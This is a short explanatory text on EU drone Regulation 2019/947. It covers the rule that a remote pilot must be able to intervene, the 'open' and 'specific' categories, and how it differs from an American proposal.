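European Union Regulation 2019/947, as adopted in 2019, says a remote pilot may fly a drone by hand or monitor an automatic flight, but must be able to intervene in both cases. It calls a flight "autonomous" if the remote pilot cannot intervene, and excludes such flights from the lowest-risk "open" category.

Flights beyond the remote pilot's sight usually fall into the "specific" category. The operator normally has to assess the risks and obtain authorisation from a national aviation authority, unless the flight fits a standard scenario with conditions set in advance. The risk assessment lets the authority decide how much human control to require based on how much it would reduce the risk.

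The American proposal relies more on approved technology and the operating company, while the European rules give a larger role to a named remote pilot. Because the European rules depend on that pilot being able to intervene, the operator's risk assessment should check that a command would reach the aircraft in the time available.
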